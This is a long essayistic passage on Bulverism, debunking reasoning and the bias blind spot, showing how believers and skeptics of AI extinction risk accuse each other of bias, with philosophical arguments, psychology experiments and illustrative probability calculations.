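The philosopher Antony Flew described a subject/motive shift, in which a discussion of whether a claim is true turns into a discussion of why somebody makes it. This shift need not involve any inference. Bulverism differs from the other three because the accuser takes the opponent's error for granted. The table gives a reply of each kind to a believer, who says AI could escape human control, and to a skeptic, who says it will not.

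| Mistake | Reply to the believer | Reply to the skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic fallacy | "That idea comes from science fiction, so it's false." | "That idea comes from company press releases, so it's false." |
| Circumstantial ad hominem | "You raise money by saying so." | "You own shares in an AI company." |
| Subject/motive shift | "Let's discuss why you need an apocalypse." | "Let's discuss why this subject upsets you." |
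| Bulverism | "Since that's nonsense, you must have caught it from your friends." | "Since the danger is obvious, you must be in denial." |

### Two faults that both camps share

Writing an accusation out as premises and a conclusion makes it easier to see where it fails. Suppose a woman says that AI has more than a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, and a man says that it does not. A skeptic might argue against her as follows:

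1. She works in AI safety.
2. People who work in AI safety gain from alarm.
3. So her claim is false.

A believer might argue against him in the same way:

1. He runs a company that builds AI.
2. People who run such companies gain from calm.
3. So his claim is false.

All four premises could be true at once. If the reasoning were valid, the chance of extinction would then be both above 10 percent and not above it, which is impossible, so the reasoning must be faulty whatever the real chance is. Each argument needs the further premise that a claim is false whenever people gain from making it, and nobody believes that. For example, a dentist who charges by the filling gains from telling patients they have cavities, but some of them do.

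Both arguments still fail if the conclusion is weakened to "probably false", because facts about who gains from a claim are not evidence against it. If the woman would have raised the alarm whatever the evidence showed, a listener learns nothing from hearing her raise it and has no reason to think extinction less likely than before.

Other accusations are circular. Here is one against believers:

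1. Nobody has a good reason to expect AI to cause extinction.
2. So people who expect it must do so out of vanity or fear.
3. Opinions that come from vanity or fear deserve no weight.
4. So believers' opinions are no reason to expect extinction.

The version against skeptics has the same structure:

1. The evidence that AI could cause extinction is overwhelming.
2. So people who have seen it and stay calm must be in denial.
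3. The opinions of people in denial deserve no weight.
4. So skeptics' calm is no reason to doubt the evidence.

In each case the first premise is the claim in dispute, and the accuser has inferred the motive from it. Philosophers call this begging the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the logician Richard Whately, in which someone argues that unlimited free speech benefits the state because it is in the community's interest for everyone to express their sentiments without limit. The premise restates the conclusion in different words. In the accusations about AI, the repetition is harder to notice because a claim about motive comes between the premise and the conclusion.

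An accusation of financial bias may be irrelevant, but it need not be circular, because anyone can look up where a person works without having an opinion about AI. Nobody can show that skeptics are in denial about the danger, however, without first showing that the danger is real. Skeptics who call warnings "hype" have the same problem, because they must first show that the danger is exaggerated.

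### Accusations offered as explanations

Lewis does not object to explaining why someone made an error once the error has been found. Alexander roughly follows this order when he lists Pinker's failed predictions about AI and then attributes his persistence to stubbornness. But this kind of explanation applies only to errors the critic has demonstrated. Pinker's failed predictions were about how capable AI would become, and their failure does not refute his separate opinion that most doom scenarios are preposterous. Alexander therefore cannot yet attribute that opinion to stubbornness.

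Lewis's order, in which one refutes a belief before explaining why people hold it, is hard to follow when the disagreement is about the future, since neither camp may be able to refute the other for years. People can still discuss motives in the meantime if they offer them as explanations, not proof. A historian can ask how a community came to fear AI without deciding whether the fear is justified, because true beliefs have histories as well as false ones.

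Hitchcock argues that real accusations of bias are usually harmless in this way. He reserves the word "fallacy" for a common mistake in reasoning that often deceives others, and he thinks these accusations do not qualify. One of his examples comes from letters about seal hunting published in a Canadian newspaper in 2006. After an executive of the Fur Council of Canada questioned Brigitte Bardot's compassion, a reader replied sarcastically that one would never accuse the executive of merely protecting the industry's profits. The reader opposed the hunt on separate grounds and mentioned the profits only to undermine the executive's credentials.

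Hitchcock's other example is less convincing. In 2005 Howard Barker, of the Meteorological Service of Canada, showed an audience a slide stating that people with much to lose from new policies were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. When asked what the audience should conclude, Barker answered that the critics "are not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". Hitchcock later suggested to him by email that such a remark is a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully, and Barker replied, "Exactly!" But the charitable reading was Hitchcock's idea, and some of the audience may have concluded that Barker had shown the critics were wrong.

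Alexander's aside about the AI company that LeCun runs has a similar effect. Alexander draws no conclusion from it, so he commits no fallacy by Hitchcock's standard, but many readers will draw their own. Hitchcock agrees that they would be mistaken to treat the bias as proof.

### Arguments and bare estimates

In Lewis's example of the bank balance, the doubter can see the accounts. Suppose instead that the man keeps them locked away and says only that he has plenty of money. Nobody else can check the sum, and his tendency toward wishful thinking becomes relevant because his word is the only evidence.

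An argument has premises and steps that other people can examine, while accepting testimony means trusting the person who gives it. Yampolskiy makes an argument about bug-free software, and a reader can ask whether one bug would really be fatal without knowing who pays him. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent, taken by itself, has no steps to examine. Accepting it means trusting his judgment, so it is fair to ask about his employer, his colleagues and his record as a forecaster. The same is true of LeCun's estimate that the risk is effectively zero.

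Much of the public evidence about expert opinion on AI risk is testimony, including the survey by Grace and colleagues and the 2023 statement on extinction. Lewis's advice to refute first and diagnose afterwards doesn't help with a bare number, which contains no reasoning to refute. Critics therefore turn to the forecaster's temperament and interests, as Pinker did when he described Alexander's percentages as moods. The forecaster is likely to take offense, because doubting a bare estimate is hard to separate from doubting the person who made it.

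Forecasters can avoid some of this trouble by showing how they reached a number. In the earlier example, five steps at 80 percent each came to about 33 percent. A critic who thinks the third step deserves only 40 percent can substitute that figure, which lowers the total to about 16 percent, without mentioning anyone's motives. The figure for each step is still somebody's judgment, so the forecast depends partly on testimony. But the forecaster and the critic now know which step they disagree about and can look for evidence on it.

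Arguments may also depend on facts that outsiders cannot check, such as the results of a company's internal tests. Marcus handled this well when he trusted Coxon's report of what people at the AI companies believe but did not accept the beliefs themselves.

Some readers cannot check an argument even when all of it is public. *defense against discourse*, a post from the rationalist community, discusses this problem while defending an article by the writer Cathy O'Neil, who sorted futurists into four types and described their backgrounds and incentives without answering their arguments. Alexander complained that she never gave a reason to expect a good or a bad future. The post replies that O'Neil was openly writing about motives, and that people who take clever arguments at face value leave themselves open to manipulation. It cites an online exchange in which Wei Dai imagined AI systems that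 could produce the most convincing case for any conclusion a user entered. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that people might come to think it risky for a browser to display text from a source they didn't trust. The post suggests that most people may already be in that position.

A reader who can't tell a sound argument from a slick one does have reason to consider who is speaking. That would justify suspending judgment, but not the inference Alexander found in O'Neil's article, that one group of futurists must be right because of who its members are.

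### When "Bulverism" becomes an excuse

People can also misuse Lewis's objection by calling every mention of a conflict of interest Bulverism. Suppose a critic points out that a speaker owns shares in an AI company, and the speaker's friends dismiss this as Bulverism. Their objection is reasonable if the speaker gave an argument that anyone can examine. But the shares are relevant if the speaker gave an estimate without reasons, or described something only insiders can see. They are also relevant to whether the speaker should run a safety test or advise a government, because those decisions depend on whom to trust.

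Even a justified complaint of Bulverism does not settle the original question. A skeptic may show that an accusation of denial is circular, but AI may still be dangerous. Some complaints of Bulverism are themselves Bulverism. A person who says "you only bring up money because you can't answer the argument" assumes that the remark about money is worthless and attributes it to a motive.

When critics suspected that Coxon stood to profit from his warning, he gave details of his equity. If he had dismissed their suspicion as Bulverism, readers could not have judged whether it was reasonable.

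## When a speaker's bias is a reason to discount what they say

When a speaker gives only an estimate, or describes something outsiders cannot check, listeners have to decide how far to trust the speaker. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015) uses "debunking" to mean giving testimony less weight because one thinks the speaker is biased. He considers debunking a practical necessity, because nobody can believe or check everything they hear.

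Debunking reasoning moves from a Bias Premise, that a thinker is biased about a particular claim, to a Debunking Conclusion, that we have reason to be less confident in what that thinker reports about it. A biased person tends to form inaccurate or unreasonable opinions on the subject, so it makes sense to rely on them less. The conclusion leaves open whether the claim is true, so it avoids the mistake that Lewis objected to. Ballantyne thinks the step from premise to conclusion is usually safe. Good evidence for the premise is harder to find, and he examines four ways of finding it.

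### Four ways to support a charge of bias

The easiest way to conclude that a speaker is biased is to start from one's own opinion. Someone who believes AI is dangerous might reason that LeCun is mistaken and that, since he is clever and well informed, only bias can explain his mistake. A skeptic could reason the same way about Hinton. Ballantyne calls this dogmatic dismissal and rejects it because it would allow anyone to dismiss any opponent, including people who know far more than they do.

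An accusation of bias is easier to defend when the evidence compels one answer and the opponent has seen that evidence. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who points out that some members of the Flat Earth Society are very clever and know about the photographs from space. In the AI debate, this reasoning might work against a skeptic who has studied AI's solutions to longstanding mathematical problems and still says that AI cannot solve any. It might also work against a believer who predicted that a certain model would end civilization within a year and, two years later, still says the forecast was right. But the *International AI Safety Report* found the evidence about loss of control inconclusive, so neither camp can fairly accuse the other of ignoring compelling evidence on that question. Ballantyne accepts this reasoning but thinks it rarely applies to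 the disagreements people care about.

A third approach is to point to something about the speaker that is known to distort judgment. In *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (2014), the philosopher David Christensen imagines attending a high-school music contest and feeling sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks Aksel was better, but he turns out to be Aksel's father. Christensen thinks he can largely ignore the man's opinion, since parents tend to overrate their children.

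Ballantyne then supposes that the father is a professional judge of music contests, trained to avoid bias toward his own students. This training is an "enlightening factor", which tends to counteract the bias, so a listener who knows about it can no longer assume that fatherhood has distorted his judgment. An accuser therefore has to show that a factor tends to bias opinions on the subject and that it applies to this speaker, and must not know of any enlightening factor. Ballantyne also requires the accuser to have searched properly for one, because otherwise anyone could meet the last condition by not looking.

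A skeptic of AI risk could discount the views of a safety researcher because donors worried about extinction pay her salary. A believer could do the same to an executive who owns shares in an AI company and says that AI will be easy to control. Before doing so, the accuser should check whether the researcher has published results that disappointed her donors, or whether the executive has delayed his own products because of worrying test results. Such a record would be a reason to think that the conflict of interest had not decided the person's opinion, though the conflict would remain.

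Ballantyne has other reasons to doubt that people carry out this strategy well. He cites experiments in which people expected others to be more biased than those others actually were. People also tend to explain behavior by a person's character and overlook the circumstances. A cyclist who crashes looks reckless, although he may have been hurrying to an appointment. Similarly, an employee of an AI company who never mentions the danger may look complacent when a contract forbids her to speak.

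The accuser must also be free of the biasing factor, or the accusation will discredit both sides. Social rewards could easily bias both. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* that people are likely to believe what their group rewards if being wrong does them almost no harm, other people scrutinize the belief, and the evidence is too complex to check easily. His example is a voter who doubts climate change. Her mistake has almost no effect on climate policy, but she could lose friends by changing her mind. Opinions about extinction from AI often meet the same conditions, both among people who fear it and among people who mock the fear. A believer who uses Joshi's argument against skeptics may therefore also have to become less confident in her own opinion.

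Finally, people may infer an opponent's bias from their own lack of it. Ballantyne calls this the self-exculpating strategy and gives the example of the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who wrote that he had more self-knowledge than many other academics and could sometimes discount their disagreement. A skeptic with no money in AI might argue that bias must explain somebody's mistake and that, since he is unbiased, the believers must be the biased ones. A believer who turned down a well-paid job at an AI company might make the same argument about skeptics.

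Ballantyne thinks people seldom have good reason to call themselves unbiased, because psychologists have found that people notice bias more readily in others than in themselves. He compares them to a pilot above 10,000 feet who knows that a lack of oxygen can ruin her reasoning without her noticing. Rechecking her fuel calculations won't reassure her, but an oxygen detector might. In the AI debate, past forecasts scored by somebody else could provide a similar check. It is also doubtful that bias explains the disagreement. Some people may lack information, a possibility that Field's survey left open.

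### Reasons that do not depend on the dispute

Christensen explains why it is fair to discount Aksel's father but not to discount someone merely for disagreeing. He imagines splitting a restaurant bill with a friend who is as good at mental arithmetic as he is. He works out that each share is $43, and she gets $45. He can't reasonably conclude that she made the mistake just because he got $43, since her disagreement casts doubt on that calculation. His belief about parents is different because it doesn't depend on how he thought Aksel played.

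Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* states a principle called Independence. Under this principle, people deciding how much weight to give someone else's opinion on a question should not rely on the reasoning behind their own opinion on it. They may therefore discount a speaker because "he owns shares in an AI company", but not because "he can't see the obvious danger" or "she believes in an absurd fantasy".

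A reason can pass this test and still be weak. Economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage helps the poor. Christensen imagines a liberal who discounts the conservative economists because economists tend to be well off and may favor policies that suit the well-off, and a conservative who discounts the liberal economists because universities tend to hire liberals. Both reasons are independent of the minimum wage dispute, but each lets people dismiss the experts who disagree with them. Similarly, in the AI debate, people can discount one side for having careers that depend on building AI and the other for having donors who fear it. Christensen warns that people are likely to overrate such reasons, because discounting an opponent indirectly supports what they already believe. He advises giving opponents more credit than one is inclined to, especially in an emotional dispute.

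Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) describes some circumstances in which an accusation of bias is more useful. One is when it gives the listener surprising information, such as that a drug's maker ran the study showing that the drug works. Others are when the accuser can quantify the bias or suggest a less biased source. By these standards, "the company ran its own safety test, and an outside laboratory has repeated it" is helpful, while "people always fear new technology" is not.

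Christensen argues that disagreement should change our minds only to the extent that we have positive reasons to think the other person is sincere, well informed and likely to reason correctly. Without this requirement, Independence might seem to make us trust everyone who can't be shown to be biased. Christensen's example is a man in an aluminum foil hat who says that most people are deluded and that Elvis told him so. The man disputes so much that hardly any neutral ground remains on which to judge him. By Christensen's standard, an anonymous account that puts the chance of extinction at 99 percent, or at zero, deserves little deference even if nobody can find a bias. Christensen also notes that appointed officials avoid saying what could get them fired, while senior academics can generally say what they like. A company spokesman who talks about AI risk is more like the official, so his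 sincerity may also be in doubt.

One objection to Independence concerns people with very good reason to be confident. Suppose Christensen has worked out the bill repeatedly, on paper and with a calculator, and always gets $43. If his friend still says $45, it seems reasonable for him to keep his answer. Christensen agrees, but says he can justify this without relying on the calculation itself. Two people who were both that careful would almost never disagree, so something strange must have happened. He knows he isn't joking or drugged, but he can't be as sure that his friend isn't. This reply helps little in a dispute between large groups, because nobody can plausibly suppose that all the experts on the other side are joking.

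The philosopher Errol Lord offers a more damaging counterexample in *From Independence to Conciliationism* (2013). A tenant at 10 Maple Street keeps getting mail for Adams, who used to live there. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, thinks Adams still lives there. It seems reasonable for the tenant to discount her opinion because he knows who lives in his apartment, but Independence rules out that reasoning. A defender could answer that the tenant may still point out that he has more evidence than Priscilla. Lord finds it bizarre that the tenant could mention having the evidence but not say what it is. Lord also argues against narrower principles, including one that applies only between people with the same evidence and equal ability. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives more counterexamples and defends a revised principle that avoids them.

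Lord's example shows that Independence is too strict as a general rule. An engineer who has seen a company's internal tests should be able to cite the results, alarming or reassuring, when she discounts an outsider's opinion. But Priscilla is uninformed rather than biased, and the tenant can correct her without mentioning her motives. When two people have much the same evidence and one accuses the other of bias, the accuser still needs a reason that doesn't assume an answer to the question in dispute.

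In *Bias*, Kelly argues that when two people accuse each other of bias, the unbiased one is generally in a better position to stand firm. A review of the book objects that being reliable doesn't make a person rational. In its example, a man with an inborn sense of direction points north correctly while blindfolded, but if he has no evidence that he has this ability, he has no more reason to trust himself than a lucky guesser does. Even if Kelly is right, his point is of little practical help to the two camps, since each thinks it is the unbiased one.

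### How much a warning is worth

A listener can use probabilities to work out how much to discount a speaker. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk from AI is high, and then hears an insider warn that it is. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk or of how real insiders behave.

An unbiased insider would warn with probability 0.6 if the risk were high and 0.1 if it were not. If a listener starts with a 20 percent estimate that the risk is high, then out of 100 such cases, the insider would warn in 12 of the 20 where it is high and in 8 of the 80 where it is not. Twelve of the 20 warnings would be correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate to 60 percent.

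Another insider would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not the risk is real, perhaps because her job depends on alarm. She warns in 18 of the 20 cases where the risk is real and 72 of the 80 where it isn't. Of these 90 warnings, 18 are correct. That is 20 percent, the same as the share of all cases where the risk is real, so the listener learns nothing about the risk from her warning.

| Insider | Chance of warning if the risk is high | Chance of warning if it is not | Estimate after a warning |
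|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% |
| Would warn either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Even chance of being either type | 0.75 | 0.5 | about 27% |
| Has reasons to stay silent | 0.3 | 0.02 | about 79% |

If the listener can't tell which of the first two types is speaking and thinks them equally likely, a warning raises the estimate to about 27 percent. This is lower than 40 percent, the midpoint between 20 and 60, because people who always warn produce more of the warnings. Hearing a warning therefore raises the chance that the speaker is such a person from 50 to about 82 percent.

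In this example, the habitual warner's bias makes her warning uninformative, so the estimate stays at 20 percent. Her warning would lower the estimate only if she were more likely to warn when the risk was low, and a salary or an anxious temperament would not normally have that effect. Similarly, an executive who would call AI safe with probability 0.9 whether the risk was high or low also leaves the estimate at 20 percent, so a listener who becomes more worried just because a company is reassuring has made a mistake.

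An unbiased speaker can still be uninformative. An outsider with no stake in AI and no information about it might warn with probability 0.3 in either case, which would also leave the estimate at 20 percent. Slate Star Codex makes the related point that people with a stake in a question may be more biased than others but also better informed. People can easily praise an insider's knowledge when they like the opinion and complain about the insider's interests when they don't.

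Listeners should also consider who chose the speaker. Ballantyne notes that a juror may discount an expert witness without thinking the expert is biased, because attorneys look for experts who help their case. Suppose a campaign group can choose from 20 unbiased insiders like the one in the example, who form their opinions independently. Even if the risk is not high, there is about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>) that at least one of them will warn that it is. A listener who knows only that the group found someone to give a warning should raise their estimate only from 20 to 22 percent. A company can produce reassurance in the same way by choosing which employees speak to reporters.

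### Statements against interest

A warning usually seems more convincing when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it, as Kokotajlo did when he risked his equity in OpenAI. The example supports this, since a warning raises the estimate to 79 percent when it comes from the insider with reasons to stay silent, but to 60 percent when it comes from the unbiased insider. However, such a warning is better evidence only if the possible loss deters people with weak evidence more than people with strong evidence. In the example, the insider with reasons to stay silent is half as likely as the unbiased insider to warn if the risk is high, and only a fifth as likely if it is not. If those reasons had halved both probabilities, to 0.3 and 0.05, a warning from either insider would have raised the estimate to 60 percent.

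That seems plausible for someone who would rather keep the money and speaks up only because she has seen something alarming. It is less plausible for someone so committed to a cause that he would make any sacrifice for it. His sacrifice is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong.

Someone who resigns from a company with a warning may also gain press attention, a job at a nonprofit or the admiration of friends who already thought the company reckless. She may have been planning to leave anyway. Suppose these rewards make an insider more willing to warn on weak evidence, so that the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.15. A warning would then raise the estimate to only about 33 percent. Listeners therefore need to know what a person gained as well as what they gave up, and details like Coxon's about his equity cover only part of that.

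Skeptical opinions can go against a speaker's interests too. A campaigner against AI might warn with probability 0.95 if the risk were high and 0.8 if it were not. Her warning would raise the estimated probability that the risk is high only from 20 to about 23 percent. But if she studied the evidence and decided not to warn, the estimate should fall to about 6 percent. As with resignations, her decision would be weaker evidence if an AI company had just offered her a job.

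Dramatic resignations can also mislead because the public hears little from other insiders. Using the example's numbers, about 30 of 100 insiders with reasons to stay silent would warn if the risk is high, and two would if it is not. If only two warned, that would be reassuring, even though either warning would be alarming by itself. In practice, insiders influence one another, so a count of warnings is less informative than this calculation suggests.

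### Weak arguments from able advocates

When a biased person has the skill and resources to find strong arguments for a claim but offers only weak ones, that can be a reason to think the claim less likely. Suppose a company hires an excellent lobbyist to argue that its AI is safe. It gives him a year and full access to its records, and he comes back with only weak arguments. If there were strong ones, he would probably have found and used them. His motivation makes the failure more informative, since a half-hearted advocate might have missed a good argument.

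The same reasoning applies to a well-funded campaigner who argues that the risk is high. Suppose, again for illustration, that she would produce only weak arguments with probability 0.2 if she were right and 0.7 if she were wrong. A listener who hears only weak arguments from her should lower the estimated probability that she is right from 20 to about 7 percent. The estimate falls because her arguments are weak, and her bias would have been no reason to lower it if they had been good.

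This exception applies less often than people might like. An advocate trying to win over voters may prefer a slogan to a careful argument because slogans work better. A company's lobbyist may know of strong evidence that its lawyers won't let him reveal. Poor arguments from strangers on social media show very little, because most of those strangers had neither the ability nor the time to find better ones.

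The listener also has to judge whether the arguments are weak. Joshi cites research in which political partisans were better at spotting mistakes in arguments for conclusions they rejected than in arguments for those they favored. Before treating an advocate's failure as evidence, a listener should at least ask people in the advocate's camp whether they consider that person one of their best.

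## Why people see bias in opponents and not in themselves

People who look for bias in an opponent seldom find as much in themselves. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, and it is the main reason Ballantyne doubts that anyone can safely call themselves unbiased. Researchers have measured the blind spot in experiments and tried to find its causes.

### Experiments on the blind spot

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students might reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 other Stanford students to compare themselves with their classmates. These students rated themselves at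 5.05 on average and their classmates at 5.85, a smaller gap. They did not think they were any less prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take, which are failings people usually notice in themselves.

Someone who claims to be less biased than average may be right, so a second experiment looked for claims that could not all be true. Of 91 students, 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on traits such as dependability and selfishness. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way, and the researchers asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 thought they had rated themselves too highly. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest. The researchers estimated that at most 46 of the 79 could have been better than average, so at least 14 of those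 60 were wrong.

In a third experiment, pairs of strangers took a supposed test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the person with the high score thought the test more valid. People in those pairs then read about the tendency to favor tests one does well on, and rated the score's influence on their partner's opinion at 4.30 out of 7 and on their own at 3.57. Most of the gap came from the high scorers, who readily attributed their partners' complaints about the test to their low scores. Low scorers saw little more bias in their partners than in themselves.

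People can also overestimate how biased others are. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) describes research by Kruger and Gilovich (1999) on married couples. Husbands and wives overestimated how much their spouses would claim credit for good outcomes, such as resolving a quarrel, and deny blame for bad ones, such as breaking household items. The paper also reviews experiments in which an offer of payment did not change students' plans to give blood, but the students assumed it would sway their peers.

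Given these results, it is risky to explain an opinion about AI by the speaker's salary, which may have less influence than an outsider expects. The salary may still have more influence than the speaker notices, just as gifts from drug companies affect what doctors prescribe even though most doctors believe that they themselves are immune.

### Three proposed causes

Psychologists have offered three main explanations of the blind spot. The first is the introspection illusion, in which people judge themselves by their thoughts and intentions but judge others by what they do. Most biases operate unconsciously, so a person who searches her thoughts for bias will usually find none and conclude that she is unbiased.

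Pronin and Kugler (2007) tested this with the same social intelligence test, and Pronin describes their experiments in *The Introspection Illusion*, her chapter of *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (Zanna, 2009). This time they told every test-taker that they had done badly. Observers who saw the results attributed more bias to test-takers who were harsher about the test, with a correlation of 0.48. Among the test-takers, the correlation between harshness and admitted bias was only 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance. Half of the observers also heard recordings of the test-takers thinking aloud, but they saw as much bias as the other observers. Distrust of the recordings probably doesn't explain this, because most observers in a separate group judged the test-takers' accounts to be genuine.

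An AI executive who examines her own motives may likewise find only a sincere belief that her product is safe, and a safety researcher may find only concern for humanity. Their critics look instead at the executive's shares and the researcher's donors. If the experiment is a guide, neither will persuade the critics by describing their motives in more detail.

The second explanation, naive realism, is that people assume they see the world as it is. They therefore expect any reasonable person with the same information to agree with them. When someone disagrees, they first suspect that the person is missing some facts. If the person isn't, they conclude that the person is biased. Reeder and colleagues (2005), whose study Ballantyne cites, asked American and Canadian students about the US president's decision to invade Iraq. Students who disagreed with the decision attributed more self-interest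 to the president than those who agreed with it. That fits naive realism, but some students may have opposed the war because they already thought the president was self-interested.

The third explanation is self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself. Ballantyne mentions a survey in which 94 percent of college teachers rated their own work as above average. Pronin and her coauthors doubt that this motive is enough to explain the blind spot, because people readily admit to some failings, such as procrastination. The researchers asked 76 travelers at San Francisco's airport about a wider range of biases and found a blind spot only for those that people rarely notice in themselves.

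However, the biases that people rarely notice were mostly the more embarrassing ones. The gap between how people saw themselves and how they saw others correlated more strongly with how embarrassing a bias was (0.70) than with how hard it was to notice (0.42). Self-enhancement may therefore matter more than the researchers' theory suggests. They concluded that the two causes reinforce each other. In their view, people try to get rid of embarrassing faults they notice, so the ones that remain tend to be those they have missed.

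### Replications, ability and training

The early samples were small and consisted largely of Stanford students, but later research has supported the main result. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, a 2022 paper in Judgment and Decision Making, reports that Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the 2002 findings in preregistered experiments, in which researchers commit to a plan in advance. In *Humans’ Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* (2023), Pronin and Hazel write that the blind spot begins in childhood, appears across cultures and affects professionals in medicine, law and investing.

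*Bias blind spot*, from doc.surf, summarizes early evidence that people who did well on tests of decision-making were no less prone to the blind spot than people who did badly. Decision-making skill is not the same as intelligence or expertise, but the result gives eminent scientists on either side of the AI risk debate little reason to think they are exempt.

Teaching people about the limits of introspection has shown promise. Pronin and Kugler had students read an article on how unconscious influences shape behavior and how little introspection reveals about them. In what seemed to be a separate study, these students rated themselves as no less biased than their classmates, while students who had read an unrelated article showed the usual blind spot. But admitting to being as biased as everyone else is easier than finding the bias in a particular opinion, and Pronin's review left open whether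 such lessons lead people to correct their judgments. Ballantyne reports that arguing against one's own first judgment, a common technique, can backfire, because people who struggle to do it may become more convinced that they were right.

### Kelly's explanation

Kelly argues in *Bias* that naive realism does not explain the blind spot well. His own explanation follows from his view that bias is a systematic departure from a standard of correctness. Suppose a believer puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20 percent and a skeptic puts it near zero. The believer will think skeptics consistently underestimate the danger, and the skeptic will think believers consistently overestimate it. Each will therefore see the other camp's errors as running in one direction, and so as biased.

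Neither can see the same pattern in their own current estimate, because anyone who decides their figure is too high will lower it. Ballantyne notes that some philosophers have similarly argued that people cannot regard any belief as biased while they hold it, although they can once they have given it up.

On Kelly's account, two careful and modest people who disagree about AI will still tend to see bias in each other. A listener therefore learns little from their accusations beyond the fact that they disagree. The introspection illusion better explains the case of the airport travelers, who were comparing themselves with strangers whose opinions they did not know. Kelly's account also allows that an opponent's mistakes may have causes other than bias, such as a lack of information.

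A review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses his gloomy conclusion about how people choose whom to trust. People with accurate views on a subject tend to judge other people and sources accurately, which makes their views more accurate still. Those with biased views tend to misjudge their sources and drift further from the truth.

Two people could disagree about whether a source is reliable even if both reason well. In a made-up example, a believer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that advanced AI is dangerous, and a skeptic thinks the chance is 20 percent. Both start reading a newsletter that they consider equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or worthless (right half the time). Its first issue says that AI is dangerous. By the rules of probability, the believer should now be about 60 percent confident that the newsletter is good, and the skeptic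 only about 34 percent. The believer should therefore trust the next issue more than the skeptic does, even if it covers a different question, such as whether a company's safety tests are sound.

Whichever of them began closer to the truth about AI now likely has the more accurate opinion of the newsletter. But both updated their opinions correctly, and neither can tell from their own perspective whose views are becoming more accurate. This supports the reviewer's objection that reliability does not make a person rational. Kelly still holds in *Bias Defended* (2024) that unbiased people generally have an advantage in a disagreement, but they could use it only if they knew they had it.

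### Why feeling unbiased is poor evidence

People can't rely on feeling unbiased, because a bias can also affect how they judge themselves. Similarly, Ballantyne's pilot, who may be short of oxygen, can't rely on rechecking her fuel calculations, because a lack of oxygen would impair the recheck too. Ballantyne also describes experiments in which the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues sat in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. During one test, onlookers saw that the two men inside had turned blue and could hardly stand, so they opened a tap to let air in. The men were indignant, and the notes from inside the chamber read "some bastard has turned tap". Haldane wrote that he had always felt sure he was sane during such experiments and realized only afterwards that he could not have been.

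Believers in AI risk who look inward for panic and find none may still be biased, as may skeptics who look for complacency. People do occasionally notice a bias as it operates. A parent umpiring a children's baseball game, for example, may feel how hard it is to call a third strike on his own child. Because this is rare, finding no bias is only very slight evidence of its absence. Suppose biased people notice their bias one time in ten, and unbiased people never think they have one. Someone with an even chance of being biased who looks inward and finds nothing should lower that estimate only from 50 to about 47 percent.

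### How accusations of bias escalate a dispute

People treat an opponent differently when they see that opponent as biased. Kennedy and Pronin (2008) studied this in a series of experiments in *When disagreement gets ugly* (designs described in Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*). In the first, participants read a university president's views on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. Varying how extreme her position was had no significant effect.

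Next, participants said how they would deal with a US senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. Each participant read a psychological profile that described the senator as either prone to bias or fairly objective. Nearly everyone preferred to cooperate, for example by listening carefully to the senator's points. But participants who read that the senator was biased were more inclined to compete, for example by attacking the senator's credibility. Unlike the survey about Iraq, this experiment shows that believing an opponent is biased can cause hostility, because the researchers chose which profile each participant read.

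In the last step, participants thought an opponent who used competitive tactics was more biased than one who cooperated, and they were more inclined to respond aggressively to the competitive one. Kennedy and Pronin call the whole process a "bias-perception conflict spiral". Disagreement makes each side think the other is biased, and that belief leads to attacks, which look like further proof of bias. The experiments support each step, but people's reactions to a description of a senator are only indirect evidence of how a public quarrel develops over months or years.

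If the spiral operates in the AI debate, skeptics whom believers accuse of denial will become less willing to listen and more likely to accuse the believers of hysteria. The believers will take this as confirmation that skeptics can't be reasoned with. The two camps should gradually argue more about motives, even if their opinions of AI grow no further apart. People who think their opponents can't be reasoned with also have less incentive to offer reasons, so those opponents may never see evidence that might have changed their minds.

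The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander partly fits this prediction. Alexander defended his personal attacks as a response to Pinker's, and Pinker used one of Alexander's taunts as a heading in his reply. But both men also wrote at length about intelligence and forecasts, so the hostility did not replace the argument. Pinker's first letter included an apology and praise, but it still received a harsh answer.

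Pronin and colleagues warn that both sides of a dispute would probably dismiss a neutral third party's verdict as biased against them. They think third parties are more useful for helping opponents find common ground. An expert panel on AI risk should therefore expect complaints from both camps even if it is fair. The complaints would not show that the panel was fair, because one that was wrong about the danger could also displease everyone.

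## Whether believers and skeptics are equally biased

If people notice bias more easily in others than in themselves, each camp in the AI debate will tend to think the other is the biased one. An onlooker who concludes that both are equally biased could mean that they have the same kinds of bias, that their biases are equally large, that equal shares of their members are biased, or that the biases change members' conclusions equally. The camps could be equal in some of these respects and not in others.

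### Four ways to be equally biased

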